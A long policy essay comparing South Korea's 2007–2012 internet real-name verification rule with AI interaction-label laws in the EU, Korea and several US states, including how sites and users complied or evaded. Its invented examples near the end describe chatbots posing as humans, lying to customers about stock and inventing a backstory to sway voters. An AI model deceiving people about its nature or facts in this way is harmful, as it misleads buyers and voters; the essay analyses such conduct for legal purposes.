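# What mandated identity disclosure online predicts about AI interaction labels

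## Korea's real-name rule and the AI label: who discloses what to whom

Between July 2007 and August 2012, South Korea required its largest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. This real-name rule was then the only one of its kind in the world, according to *Identifying the Problem* (2009), an early legal study of it. The government hoped people would write fewer insults, libels and rumours if they knew the police could find them.

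Two newer laws, the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Framework Act, require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Both disclosure duties took effect in 2026. The notice, called an AI interaction label, might be a line at the top of a chat window or a sentence at the start of a phone call.

Korea's real-name rule and AI labeling laws both rest on the idea that online conversation goes better when somebody knows who or what is speaking. The Korean rule ran for five years, long enough for researchers and judges to examine the results, while the AI duties are much newer. Whether Korea's experience predicts what AI labels will do depends a good deal on what the Korean rule required, which many accounts get wrong, partly because of its name.

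### Election sites first, then the portals

The government's first attempt failed. In 2003 the Ministry of Information and Communication asked four big web portals (Yahoo Korea, Daum, NHN and NeoWiz) to help build a registration system, according to Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. Kim (2007) recalled in the Korea Times article *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* that most internet users opposed it.

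Politicians then began with their own campaigns. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim's study of two Korean discussion forums, describes how online supporters' clubs mobilised young voters for the winner of the 2002 presidential election while rumour and defamation flooded the web. The National Assembly responded by requiring users of election-related sites to prove their identity with a resident registration number, the 13-digit number that the state issues to every resident. Caragliano dates this requirement to a 2004 amendment of the Public Official Election Act, while Cho and Kim date it to 2005, as does Lyou in *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*. Legislators probably wrote it into the Act in 2004 and put it into working form a year later. Lyou suspects that they also wanted to control the growing influence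 of online media.

Public opinion turned in 2005, when somebody posted a photograph of a young woman who had not cleaned up after her dog on the subway, and strangers found and published her name, age and school. Kim reported that the police failed to catch them because they had not used their real names. Police counts of online crime were also rising, from 119,000 cases in 2002 to more than 200,000 in 2004. The ministry's remedy for a scandal about exposed personal data was to have websites collect more of it.

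On 26 January 2007 the National Assembly added a general verification duty to the Communications Network Act, the country's main internet statute. The two leading portals, Naver and Daum, began a trial on 1 July. At the end of that month the ministry extended the duty to 21 portals with more than 300,000 visitors a day, 14 online media sites with more than 200,000, and the websites of 1,150 public agencies. The law already allowed the ministry to include sites with 100,000 visitors, but an official told Kim that it had no immediate plan to do so. After several celebrity suicides that press reports linked to online slander, a decree of 28 January 2009 lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for every type of service.

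The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the judgment that ended the rule, contains the best record of its reach. Apart from public agencies, the rule applied to 35 websites in 2007, 37 in 2008, 153 in 2009, 167 in 2010 and 146 in 2011. The 2007 figure matches the 21 portals and 14 media sites covered at launch. Cho and Kim give 37 for 2007, which is the judgment's figure for 2008. Each year the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, picked the sites using traffic estimates from three research agencies. It left out blogs, personal homepages, members-only sites and social networks because it considered them private spaces.

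The judges seem to have been undecided about how widely the rule applied. They described its coverage of 146 sites in 2011 as "approaching a near universal application", but later in the same judgment they wrote of a "very limited user environment", since users were moving to mobile and social networking services outside the rule. Both descriptions can be true, because the rule covered most of the big Korean message boards, but those boards hosted a shrinking share of Korean conversation.

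On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the general duty on grounds of free expression and control over personal data. Some identity checks remained. An activist quoted by Lee (2012) for the Associated Press complained that teenagers and their parents still had to verify their names to play online games. The election-time rule lasted until 2021. Verification on the message boards of public institutions is still lawful because the Court upheld it in *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022), by five votes to four according to Asia Business Daily.

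### How a user got verified

The Constitutional Court of Korea set out the mechanics in some detail. In practice they ran roughly like this:

1. A user who wanted to post on a covered site typed in a name and resident registration number, or a mobile phone or credit card number.
2. The site passed these details to an outside checking service, usually a credit rating agency, which confirmed the person's identity. The decree also allowed digital certificates, fax and face-to-face checks, but sites seldom used them.
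3. The user then posted, on most sites under a screen name.
4. The site kept the verification record from the moment the post appeared until six months after it came down. If nobody ever deleted the post, the site might hold the record indefinitely.
5. If the post led to a complaint, the authorities had somebody to ask. Investigators could request the data from the site, and Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), by the advocacy group that grew out of the court case, describes them doing so without a warrant and without telling the writer.

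The law made websites responsible for verifying their users. The regulator could order a site that did not verify its users to do so, and a site that ignored the order faced a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000 at 2026 exchange rates). The writer's risk came from the penalties for online libel, which Cho and Kim put at up to three years in prison or a fine of 20 million won. Verification made writers who committed libel more likely to be punished.

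Foreigners and many Koreans abroad had no resident registration number, so they could not pass the usual identity check and could not post. The Act's definition of a "user" also covered readers, but the regulator applied the rule only to people who posted.

According to a footnote in Cho and Kim, most large Korean websites already checked identities at sign-up before July 2007, so existing members had nothing further to do. For them, the law changed the publicity around tracing much more than it changed what the site knew. Any comparison of comments before and after that date therefore measures the effect of a smaller change than a move from full anonymity to full identification.

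### Verified is not the same as named

Korea's real-name rule did not require people to post under their real names, although Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) said it required them to "use their real names" when posting, an easy mistake given the rule's name. The regulator told the Constitutional Court that names did not have to be public. Caragliano notes that users could keep their screen names, and most sites let them. Cho and Kim studied two forums that were both subject to the law. The portal's forum showed nicknames, while the newspaper's showed real names because of the newspaper's own policy, which did not depend on the law.

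Nobody can identify an anonymous writer. A pseudonymous writer has a lasting screen name that readers cannot connect to a person, although the site operator may be able to. Identity verification only requires writers to prove who they are to the operator, so a verified writer can still be pseudonymous, as was normal under the real-name rule.

Cho and Kim describe the law as a switch from an "unlinkable" pseudonym to a "publicly pseudonymous" condition. That seems too strong, because they define a public pseudonym as one whose owner everybody knows or can easily discover. Korean readers could not find out who owned a pseudonym, although the site and the checking service could, and the police could through them.

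The later dispute centered on whether this took away anonymity. The regulator argued that anonymous expression was intact because readers never saw a name. The Constitutional Court of Korea defined freedom of anonymous expression as including speech "without disclosing one's identity to anyone", and by that definition users had already lost anonymity when the operator stored their identity in its database.

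The closest Korean analogue to an AI label was the "real name verification mark" required during election campaigns. Posts on news sites that supported or opposed a party or candidate had to carry the mark, and sites had to delete posts without one or pay a fine. The mark showed readers that someone had verified the writer's identity, but not who the writer was. Three dissenting judges relied on this to argue that the writer remained anonymous, but the majority struck the provisions down in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021).

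### The AI label beside it

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots, AI agents, voice assistants and avatars so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The disclosure concerns the system's "artificial, non-human nature", in the words of *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It is meant to help people recognise AI and so reduce deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026).

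South Korea's AI labeling rule, Article 31(1) of the AI Framework Act (also translated as the AI Basic Act), requires a business that offers a product using generative AI, or AI in certain high-stakes uses, to notify users in advance. The maximum fine is again 30 million won (Park 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). The ministry has put off fines for at least a year except in cases of serious harm, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

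| | Real-name rule, 2007–2012 | AI interaction label |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is identified | The person who posts | The system that answers |
| To whom | The site operator, and through it the police and courts; most readers saw a screen name | The person using the system |
| As an individual or a kind of thing | An individual, by name and number | A kind of thing: an AI and not a human |
| Who bears the duty | The operator of a large website | The provider of the AI system (EU); the business offering the AI product (Korea) |
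| Behaviour the law hopes to change | The writer's: fewer insults, libels and illegal posts | Mainly the user's: less misplaced trust, fewer people deceived |

Korea's real-name rule was meant to change how people wrote by putting their real names on file, though most readers still saw only a screen name. An AI label puts no name on file and is meant to affect the person reading. The threat of a libel suit can't deter a chatbot, but it might deter the company behind it, and a company that has to disclose its bot may script it differently. An AI label could therefore have some deterrent effect like the Korean rule's, but only as a by-product.

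The "to whom" row is also less settled than it looks. Park points out that the Korean ministry counts a company that buys an AI hiring tool as the tool's user, so the supplier is required to notify the company but not the job applicant whom the tool assesses, even though the applicant needs to know.

### Five things that have to hold

For a disclosure mandate to do any good, several conditions have to hold in a row:

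1. The law covers the actors who cause the problem.
2. Those actors obey it.
3. The disclosure reaches somebody who notices it.
4. Somebody behaves differently as a result.
5. The law survives in court.

Korea's real-name rule is most useful as evidence about coverage and compliance. The regulator decided which services to cover by traffic and type, and the number covered changed with those criteria. Google disabled uploads and comments on its Korean YouTube site rather than verify users' identities. AI laws also have to define whom they cover. South Korea's applies to businesses that supply AI products, and the law firm Shin & Kim explains that someone who merely uses such a product to make content doesn't have to give notice. Someone who uses a chatbot product to pose as a human stranger on a dating site would seem to fall outside the law too.

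Korea's experience offers almost no evidence on whether people notice a disclosure. The general rule showed readers nothing. The election rule did show them a mark, but it ended without a measurement of whether they looked at it. This gap matters because the AI duty depends on people seeing the disclosure, and Korean law lets a company meet that duty with a line in the terms of use.

There is more evidence on conduct, but it concerns human writers who may have feared prosecution. It is relevant to people who run deceptive bots, since they could also face legal action. Experiments with labelled chatbots are a better guide to how customers or voters react when they learn they are dealing with a machine. The court rulings are partly relevant. The 2012 judgment protected people who wanted to speak without giving their names, and a chatbot label names nobody. But the Court also asked whether the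 rule achieved enough to justify its burdens, and a judge could ask the same about an AI label.

The Korean parallel can suggest what to expect from AI labels, but those expectations need testing. Even in Korea, the rule's effects were hard to establish. In July 2007, less than a month into the trial on Naver and Daum, a ministry official told Kim that nasty postings had "plummeted", while a Daum spokeswoman said the measure had "hardly worked". The rule reached all the big sites within weeks, so Cho and Kim had no comparable Korean site without it and had to compare against the same months of the previous year. Researchers studying AI labels can show the label to only half the participants, and where such an experiment exists, it should outweigh the Korean parallel. The parallel is most useful for questions that a short experiment cannot answer, such as how companies and users respond to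 a mandate after they have had a few years to get used to it.

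## What bot-disclosure and AI-interaction laws require

Korea's regulator decided which websites the real-name rule covered mainly by how many visitors they had. Bot-disclosure laws depend on conditions such as whether someone meant to deceive, whether a reasonable person would have been fooled, or whether the user asked if they were talking to a bot. The operators of two chatbots that behave identically can therefore have different duties, and people can mistake a chatbot for a human without anyone breaking the law.

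### California's SB 1001, element by element

California's SB 1001 took effect in July 2019, when few chatbots could pass for a person for long. People often describe it as a law that makes bots identify themselves. Its main provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is really a ban on one kind of deceit. A deployer breaks it only if all of these hold:

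1. The account is a bot, which the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines as an automated online account with little or no human hand in what it does or posts.
2. The bot communicates online with somebody in California.
3. The deployer intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. The deployer does so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
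5. The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Each element excludes some bots. An account that a human takes over after a few automated exchanges might not count as a bot, according to ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' association. A bot that poses as a human to gather personal information or befriend a lonely person is excluded because its purpose is not to influence a sale or vote.

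The fourth element matters most because it requires deception about the content of the communication, in addition to deception about the bot's identity. Suppose a company gives its bot a human name and face, and the bot then describes the company's products accurately. The company has misled people about the bot's identity but, on the natural reading, not about the content of what it told them. The claim "I'm a person" could itself be counted as content, but then the fourth element would add nothing to the third, and courts are usually reluctant to treat part of a statute as redundant.

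SB 1001 makes disclosure a defence. A deployer who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under it, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people. Deployers who would not otherwise be breaking SB 1001 do not have to disclose. If a deployer has disclosed the bot, lying about the goods does not breach SB 1001, but false-advertising law still applies because SB 1001's duties add to those in other laws.

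SB 1001 sets no fine and gives deceived customers or voters no right to sue. Enforcers have to rely on California's general consumer law.

### What the 10 million visitors attach to

Summaries of SB 1001 disagree about whether it applies only to very large sites. ABTL says it covers only bots on social media platforms with at least 10 million users, not bots on retail websites. If that were right, SB 1001 would resemble Korea's real-name rule, which also applied only to sites above a traffic threshold.

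The ban in California's bot law covers bots that communicate "online", which the law defines as appearing on any public-facing website or app, with no minimum size. A bot on a small shop's website is therefore covered if the law's other conditions are met. The law also defines an "online platform" as a public-facing site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users for most of the past year, but the ban does not use that term. The term has legal effect only in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 17942* (2018), which states that the law imposes no duty on the platforms' service providers, such as web hosts.

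The definition, including its size threshold, is probably left over from an earlier draft. In May 2018 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) described a bill that required large platforms to let users report deceptive bots, to investigate the reports quickly and to pass information about violators to the Attorney General. A size threshold made sense for that duty, but legislators later dropped the duty and kept the definition. The draft was closer to the Korean approach because it relied on big websites to police the people who posted on them.

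Even legislative staff have misstated the legal definition of a bot. *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises existing law as defining a bot as an automated account "on an online platform", but the statute's definition does not include those words.

### From deceit to a duty to tell

That committee was considering AB 410, which would have changed SB 1001 to require every bot, whatever its purpose, to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and refrain from misleading people about its identity. The bill as introduced placed these duties on the bot. The committee proposed moving them to the person using the bot and adding an express way to enforce them. AB 410 passed the Assembly but stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to the bill record in the California Legislature's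 *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

Other states had already moved away from California's intent test. Maine's 2025 chatbot law bars a business from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business gives clear notice. The law does not require proof that the business intended to deceive anyone or that the chatbot made any other false statement.

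Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, a business that used generative AI to deal with consumers had to disclose it when a consumer asked, and members of licensed professions had to disclose it without being asked. Amendments in 2025 narrowed both duties. The consumer's request now has to be clear and unambiguous, and professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions. The amendments also protect a business whose AI identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction, which gives cautious companies a reason to disclose before anyone asks.

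A duty to disclose on request works only for people who already suspect they are talking to a bot. But those people get a definite answer when it matters to them, whereas a notice at the top of a window may have scrolled out of sight.

### Companion chatbots

Most new American disclosure duties concern companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, internal business purposes or technical help, video game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

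California's SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot platform, meaning whoever makes it available to users in the state, to give clear and conspicuous notice that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into believing it is. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI whether or not anyone would be misled. It must also remind the minor to take a break, and repeat that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours of continuing conversation. Unlike SB 1001, SB 243 lets an injured person sue, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

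New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell every user, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not the user could have been fooled. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and then at least every three hours.

California is already replacing its three-hour reminder. The governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Even OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's clause on known minors and requires a notice that the operator reinforces "periodically during extended interactions",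 without fixing an interval. By default it also limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, so a child on those settings would never reach a three-hour reminder.

California bills normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the new notice requirement starts on 1 July 2027. California will therefore apparently have no rule in the first half of 2027 requiring companion chatbots to keep reminding children that they are talking to an AI.

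SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. New York added a similar ban on 28 October 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that from January 2027 companion chatbots there may not suggest to anyone under 18 that they are a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst he quotes, sees states moving beyond disclosure to regulating chatbots' design and behavior. She also thinks several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which could make them hard to enforce.

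These bans fill a gap left by on-screen notices, because a chatbot can contradict an operator's accurate notice in conversation. A lonely fourteen-year-old may give more weight to the conversation than to the notice.

Protecting minors also requires finding out who is a minor, which brings the AI laws back to something like Korean identity verification. SB 1119 makes operators either determine users' ages or give everyone the main protections for children. New York will require providers to use several methods of checking age, at least one of them not dependent on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Korean websites, by contrast, had to keep their verification records. New York's deletion rule limits how much data can leak, but a user there may still have to prove their age before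 a chatbot has to disclose anything about itself.

### How many states, and whether Congress will override them

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. Maine and Utah also require some AI disclosure, under laws that cover consumer dealings more generally, so at least fourteen states have such a requirement.

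Of the twelve laws, five (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only bots that have human-like features and a lasting relationship with the user. Every law except Hawaii's exempts bots with business purposes or other narrow functions, so ordinary sales and support bots are usually not covered.

Washington's and Oregon's laws both take effect in January 2027. According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington's goes furthest on identity because it requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states apply this protection only to minors. Oregon's law lets people sue for $1,000 per violation. This fixed amount makes lawsuits much more likely, since people can rarely prove a financial loss from a missing notice.

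More laws are probably coming. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

Congress could still override these state laws. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later more of them were doing so (Associated Press, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had passed neither by late October 2026, so the state laws stand. How much of them would survive depends on wording that Congress has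 not settled, especially whether it exempts child-safety laws.

### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule, which has applied since August 2026, covers any AI system that interacts directly with people, not only companions. It has no intent test and is not limited to listed purposes. Providers must give people clear and distinguishable notice no later than the first interaction.

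An exception applies where the AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", taking the context into account. A robot voice reading out a menu of options would probably qualify. The test is similar to the one in SB 243, which is whether a reasonable person would be misled. Under both, the more convincingly human a company makes its chatbot, the weaker its case for staying silent. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offences.

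Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer who buys a finished chatbot has no duty under that provision. SB 1001, by contrast, applies only to the person using the bot. The European approach makes sense for mass-market products, because one design decision can put a disclosure in front of millions of users. It works less well against a fraudster who adapts a downloadable model and deliberately leaves the result unnamed.

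Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the lower figure applies. Korean websites faced much smaller fines under the real-name rule.

The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks before the duty began. They cover who has to act, which interactive systems count and when the obviousness exception applies. In *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the law firm William Fry calls them the Commission's first comprehensive interpretation of the provision. The guidelines are not binding, but in its *EU AI Act Update*, Stephenson Harwood expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the rule. The Commission cannot formally adopt them until it has the text in every official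 language, so companies had to prepare from late guidance that was not yet formally adopted.

### Korea and China

South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires advance notice. Because of a grace period on fines, most companies face little more than official advice for at least the first year.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are mainly about content labels. Services that generate text, images, audio or video must add both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the material must check for the hidden labels, and users who post AI-generated material must declare it. For chat, a visible sign in the interface is enough, so there a content label works much like an AI interaction label. Unlike SB 1001 and Article 50(1), the measures divide responsibility among the AI service,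 the platform and the person who posts.

### The laws by trigger and by who must act

| What triggers the duty | Law | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive, for a sale or a vote | California SB 1001 | The deployer |
| A reasonable person would be misled | Maine; California SB 243 (all users) | The business using the chatbot; the companion operator |
| The user asks | Utah | The business dealing with the consumer |
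| The interaction starts | EU Article 50(1), unless obvious; South Korea; New York's companion law | The provider; the business offering the AI product; the companion operator |
| Time passes | New York, every three hours; California, every three hours for known minors, then "periodically" for children from July 2027 | The companion operator |
| The chatbot might claim to be human | Washington (any user); New York and California SB 1119 (minors) | The provider or operator |

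The duties in the top rows of the table are the hardest to enforce, because someone has to establish what the deployer intended or what a reasonable person would have believed. A tester can check a duty to disclose at the start of a conversation by opening the app, and a duty to disclose at intervals by waiting three hours.

SB 1001, SB 243 and Article 50(1) require telling users that the speaker is an AI, but not what it has been instructed to achieve or for whom. California requires more of callers who use automatic dialling machines. Before a recorded message can play, a live person must state the nature of the call and the caller's name, address and telephone number, ask whether the person called agrees to hear the message, and say whether it uses an artificial voice.

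### Three chatbots under three laws

The examples below are invented, and assume that each chatbot has users in both California and the EU in December 2026.

If a furniture shop puts an AI agent called Jenna on its website, with a stock photograph of a woman in a headset, the name and photograph are evidence that the shop means to mislead customers about what Jenna is. The shop probably still complies with SB 1001 if Jenna describes the sofas accurately. But if she tells a customer that she has owned the same sofa for years, or that only two are left when the warehouse is full, the shop breaks the law, however few visitors its website gets. A clear notice that Jenna is a bot would protect the shop under SB 1001 in either case.

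SB 243 does not apply, because Jenna is used only for customer service and forms no lasting relationships. Article 50(1) applies, and the headset photograph makes it hard to argue that Jenna is obviously an AI. If the shop bought Jenna as a finished product, the vendor has to build in the notice. If the shop had Jenna developed and launched the bot under its own name, the shop is the provider and has to build in the notice itself.

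Suppose a candidate's team uses a chatbot to exchange private messages with undecided voters as "Dave", supposedly a retired neighbour. SB 1001 covers attempts to influence a vote, and the team plainly intends to mislead people about Dave's identity. If the chatbot makes up claims about the opponent, the law clearly applies. If it describes the candidate's policies accurately, the case depends on whether Dave's invented life counts as "content". A story about how the candidate's clinic saved his wife almost certainly does, since it gives voters a false reason to support the candidate. A bare claim to live nearby is much harder to classify.

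SB 243 would apply only if Dave could sustain a relationship that met people's social needs, and a few messages before polling day would not do that. Article 50(1) requires that voters learn Dave is an AI by his first message, whether or not he is truthful and whomever he supports. If the account only published posts and never talked to anyone, Article 50(1) would probably not apply, and the relevant rules would be the AI Act's separate ones on content.

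A companion app sells "Mira, your AI friend" by monthly subscription. Mira remembers what users say and asks about it the next day. SB 1001 does little to restrict this app. Mira may coax users into a more expensive plan, which is a sale, but the company has not hidden that Mira is an AI.

SB 243 covers Mira, but its requirements depend on the user. An adult who downloaded an app with "AI" in its name would probably not be misled, so the company need not give him a notice, even if he becomes attached to the chatbot. If the company knows a user is 15, it must give her the disclosure and a reminder every three hours. If it doesn't know her age, the same rule applies to her as to the adult.

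The company also has a good argument that Mira is obviously an AI under Article 50(1). The argument is weaker if the company markets Mira to children, because under the AI Act's preamble, providers should take account of users who are vulnerable because of age or disability. New York's companion law has no exception for obvious AIs, so Mira's adult users there get the notice when they start talking to her and again three hours later.

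## How Korean sites and users obeyed or avoided the rule

Nearly every website that the real-name rule covered obeyed it. The lower threshold of 100,000 daily visitors took effect on 1 April 2009. Later that month, an official at the regulator said that 152 of the 153 sites above it were verifying their users, according to *Google Avoids Regulations, Korean Portals Not So Lucky* (Kim, 2009). Microsoft and Yahoo had complied along with the Korean companies, and YouTube was the only site that had not.

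The 99 per cent compliance rate counts every website equally, regardless of how much conversation each one hosted. Koreans who didn't want to verify their identity could post in the many places where the rule did not apply.

### Exempt services

The exemption for blogs, social networks and other spaces that the regulator considered private made little difference on Korean services. The big portals demanded a resident registration number even for email and blogs, as Jeong Eung-hwi of the Green Consumer Network complained to Kim. People who wanted a blog without giving their number often had to use a foreign company.

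This probably explains why Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* describes Cyworld, then the leading Korean social network, as subject to the rule and Facebook and Twitter as exempt, although the regulator's policy exempted all social networks. The difference that mattered to users was that the foreign companies asked for less information at signup.

Bloter, an online technology magazine, used this difference by letting readers comment on its articles through their Twitter, Facebook or Me2Day accounts instead of logging in to its own site. The comments appeared below the articles, but many were stored on foreign servers that the Korean authorities could hardly reach, according to *Inadvertent progress* (Kim, 2010). Bloter's traffic jumped, and larger news organisations adopted the idea. Two government ministries and the Seoul city government were soon publishing feedback from social media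 users on their own websites, while the regulator was paying a law firm to determine whether such comments broke the rule.

Sites with fewer than 100,000 daily visitors were also exempt. Media Today, a news site, learned in February 2010 that its traffic had put it on that year's list of covered sites, and it had to start verifying users on 1 April. It complained to the Constitutional Court of Korea that verification was expensive to set up and so inconvenient that the site lost users and income. Media Today had reason to stress its losses because it was suing to end the rule, and the judgment's summary of the complaint gives no figures. But a commenter who found verification annoying could easily have moved to a smaller, exempt news site. Researchers later compared the comments people wrote on verifying and non-verifying news sites.

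### YouTube's country setting

On 9 April 2009, Google switched off video uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean site rather than verify users' identities. YouTube had asked users only for a user name, a password and an email address. If Google had verified Koreans, the government could later have demanded their details, and Google did not want other countries to see it agree to that. Koreans could still watch videos and read comments (Kim, 2009, *Google Refuses to Bow to Gov't Pressure*).

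Google said in its announcement that the change affected only the Korean site, so users could still upload and comment by choosing another country's version. Kim joked that anyone could beat the real-name system by double-clicking. *South Koreans not allowed to upload to Youtube* (2009), a blog post, quotes the error message for the Korean setting, in which Google told users it had "voluntarily disabled this functionality" because of the verification law.

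One official suggested on the day that a site without uploads or comments might fall outside the rule, and the regulator exempted Google after a legal review, according to Global Voices' *South Korea*. Korean companies, which had spent money on software, monitoring and security to comply, complained that the exemption put them at a disadvantage.

Smartphones widened the exemption. Early in 2010 Google blocked YouTube uploads from a new Motorola phone that ran its Android software, because it assumed the rule would apply to phones. iPhone owners on a rival network, KT, were uploading without restriction. KT briefly held back its own first Android phone while it waited for the regulator to decide.

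By then YouTube's Korean address led to its global site. Cho Hae-geun, an official at the regulator, said that a global service running on American servers "can't be covered by local Internet regulations" (Kim, 2010, *Smartphones Bypass Korea-Specific Rules*). This was not the regulator's final view, but by August it had admitted that it could do nothing about uploads from iPhones. Google restored uploads and comments on the Korean setting in September 2012, two weeks after the Constitutional Court struck down the rule (The Next Web, 2012).

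### How many people moved

KoreanClick, a Korean consultancy, estimated that YouTube's share of the time people spent on video-sharing sites rose from 36 per cent in May 2009 to 43 per cent in June. The share of Pandora TV, the Korean market leader, fell from 41 to 34 per cent. Korea Information Society's *Korean Netizens Flock to YouTube, Making it Number One* (2009) noted that people had expected YouTube to lose ground after it blocked uploads, and linked its rise partly to the goodwill Google had earned.

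These figures are weak evidence that speech moved, because they cover only two months, both after the block, and measure watching, which never required verification. The blog also reported that Korean-language contributions to YouTube had increased markedly since April. Contributions would be the right measure, but the blog gave no number.

The Asia Business Daily's *Political Circles Snapping at Every Opportunity* reports that YouTube's market share rose from 2 per cent in 2008 to 74 per cent five years later, while Pandora TV's fell from 42 to 4 per cent. The newspaper gives no source for these figures, and they are not easy to reconcile with KoreanClick's. If both are right, YouTube's share grew from 2 per cent to 36 per cent between 2008 and May 2009, and most of that growth probably came before Google blocked anything. Large Korean video-sharing sites had been under the rule since 2007,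 so it may have helped YouTube before the block, but so may many other things. The newspaper concedes that the rule alone can hardly explain what happened to the two companies.

Korean viewers did not go back to Korean video sites when the rule ended. Yoon (2017) reported in *YouTube outruns mobile video services* that YouTube had 73 per cent of the time Koreans spent watching mobile video in May 2017, while its nearest Korean rival, Afreeca TV, had 5 per cent. The rule may have pushed people onto YouTube, and they then got used to it. But YouTube also dominates online video in many countries that never had a real-name rule, so it might well have done so in Korea anyway.

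Social network users may also have switched sites for reasons other than the rule. Cyworld had half of Korea's social media users in 2010, according to Open Net's *Intermediary liability*, whose author believed that Facebook was by far the most widely used network by 2014. In between, millions of Koreans bought smartphones and hackers broke into Cyworld, and either could have led users to leave Cyworld.

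The evidence on email is only anecdotal. Choi, a 33-year-old office worker, told Kim that friends were switching to Gmail and Hotmail. He had closed his own Korean blog and opened one on Google's Blogger, although he found it dull and badly designed. But the rule never covered email, and it exempted blogs. Choi was worried about government monitoring in general and disliked how freely Korean companies deleted posts. His friends also had good reason to prefer Gmail, because investigators of the 2008 anti-government protests had searched email records held by Daum and Naver, while Google had refused to cooperate.

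Korean newspapers called this movement "cyber exile". An official at Daum told Kim that the exiles were too few to have an immediate effect on business. The statement is fairly credible because, although Daum might have wanted to reassure advertisers, it was also complaining about regulation at the time and would have gained from exaggerating its losses. But Exile Korea, a website set up on foreign servers, was getting hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, more than enough to put it under the rule if the regulator could have reached it.

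These figures suggest that some Koreans left Korean sites to avoid the rule, or the wider surveillance it was part of, and that leaving was easy. They don't measure what share of Korean online speech moved with them.

### Who wanted to leave

Han and Kim (2011), in *Effectiveness of the Internet Real-Name Verification Law*, examined who opposed the rule and how they intended to respond. Opposition was stronger among people who were younger, more progressive, more interested in politics, more concerned about privacy and more active in online debate.

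Han and Kim then used a structural equation model, a statistical method for testing a chain of relationships between survey answers. People who took part more in online debate viewed the rule more negatively, and people who viewed it more negatively were more inclined to censor themselves, to move to foreign sites ("cyber asylum"), or to choose "service asylum", which apparently meant switching to kinds of service the rule did not cover.

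The study measured intentions, which people don't always act on. A model of this kind also can't establish whether opposition to the rule came first, since someone might have turned against it after moving to a foreign site. But the result fits what Lee reported in 2012, that popular online pundits and critics of the government had taken refuge in services such as Google and Twitter.

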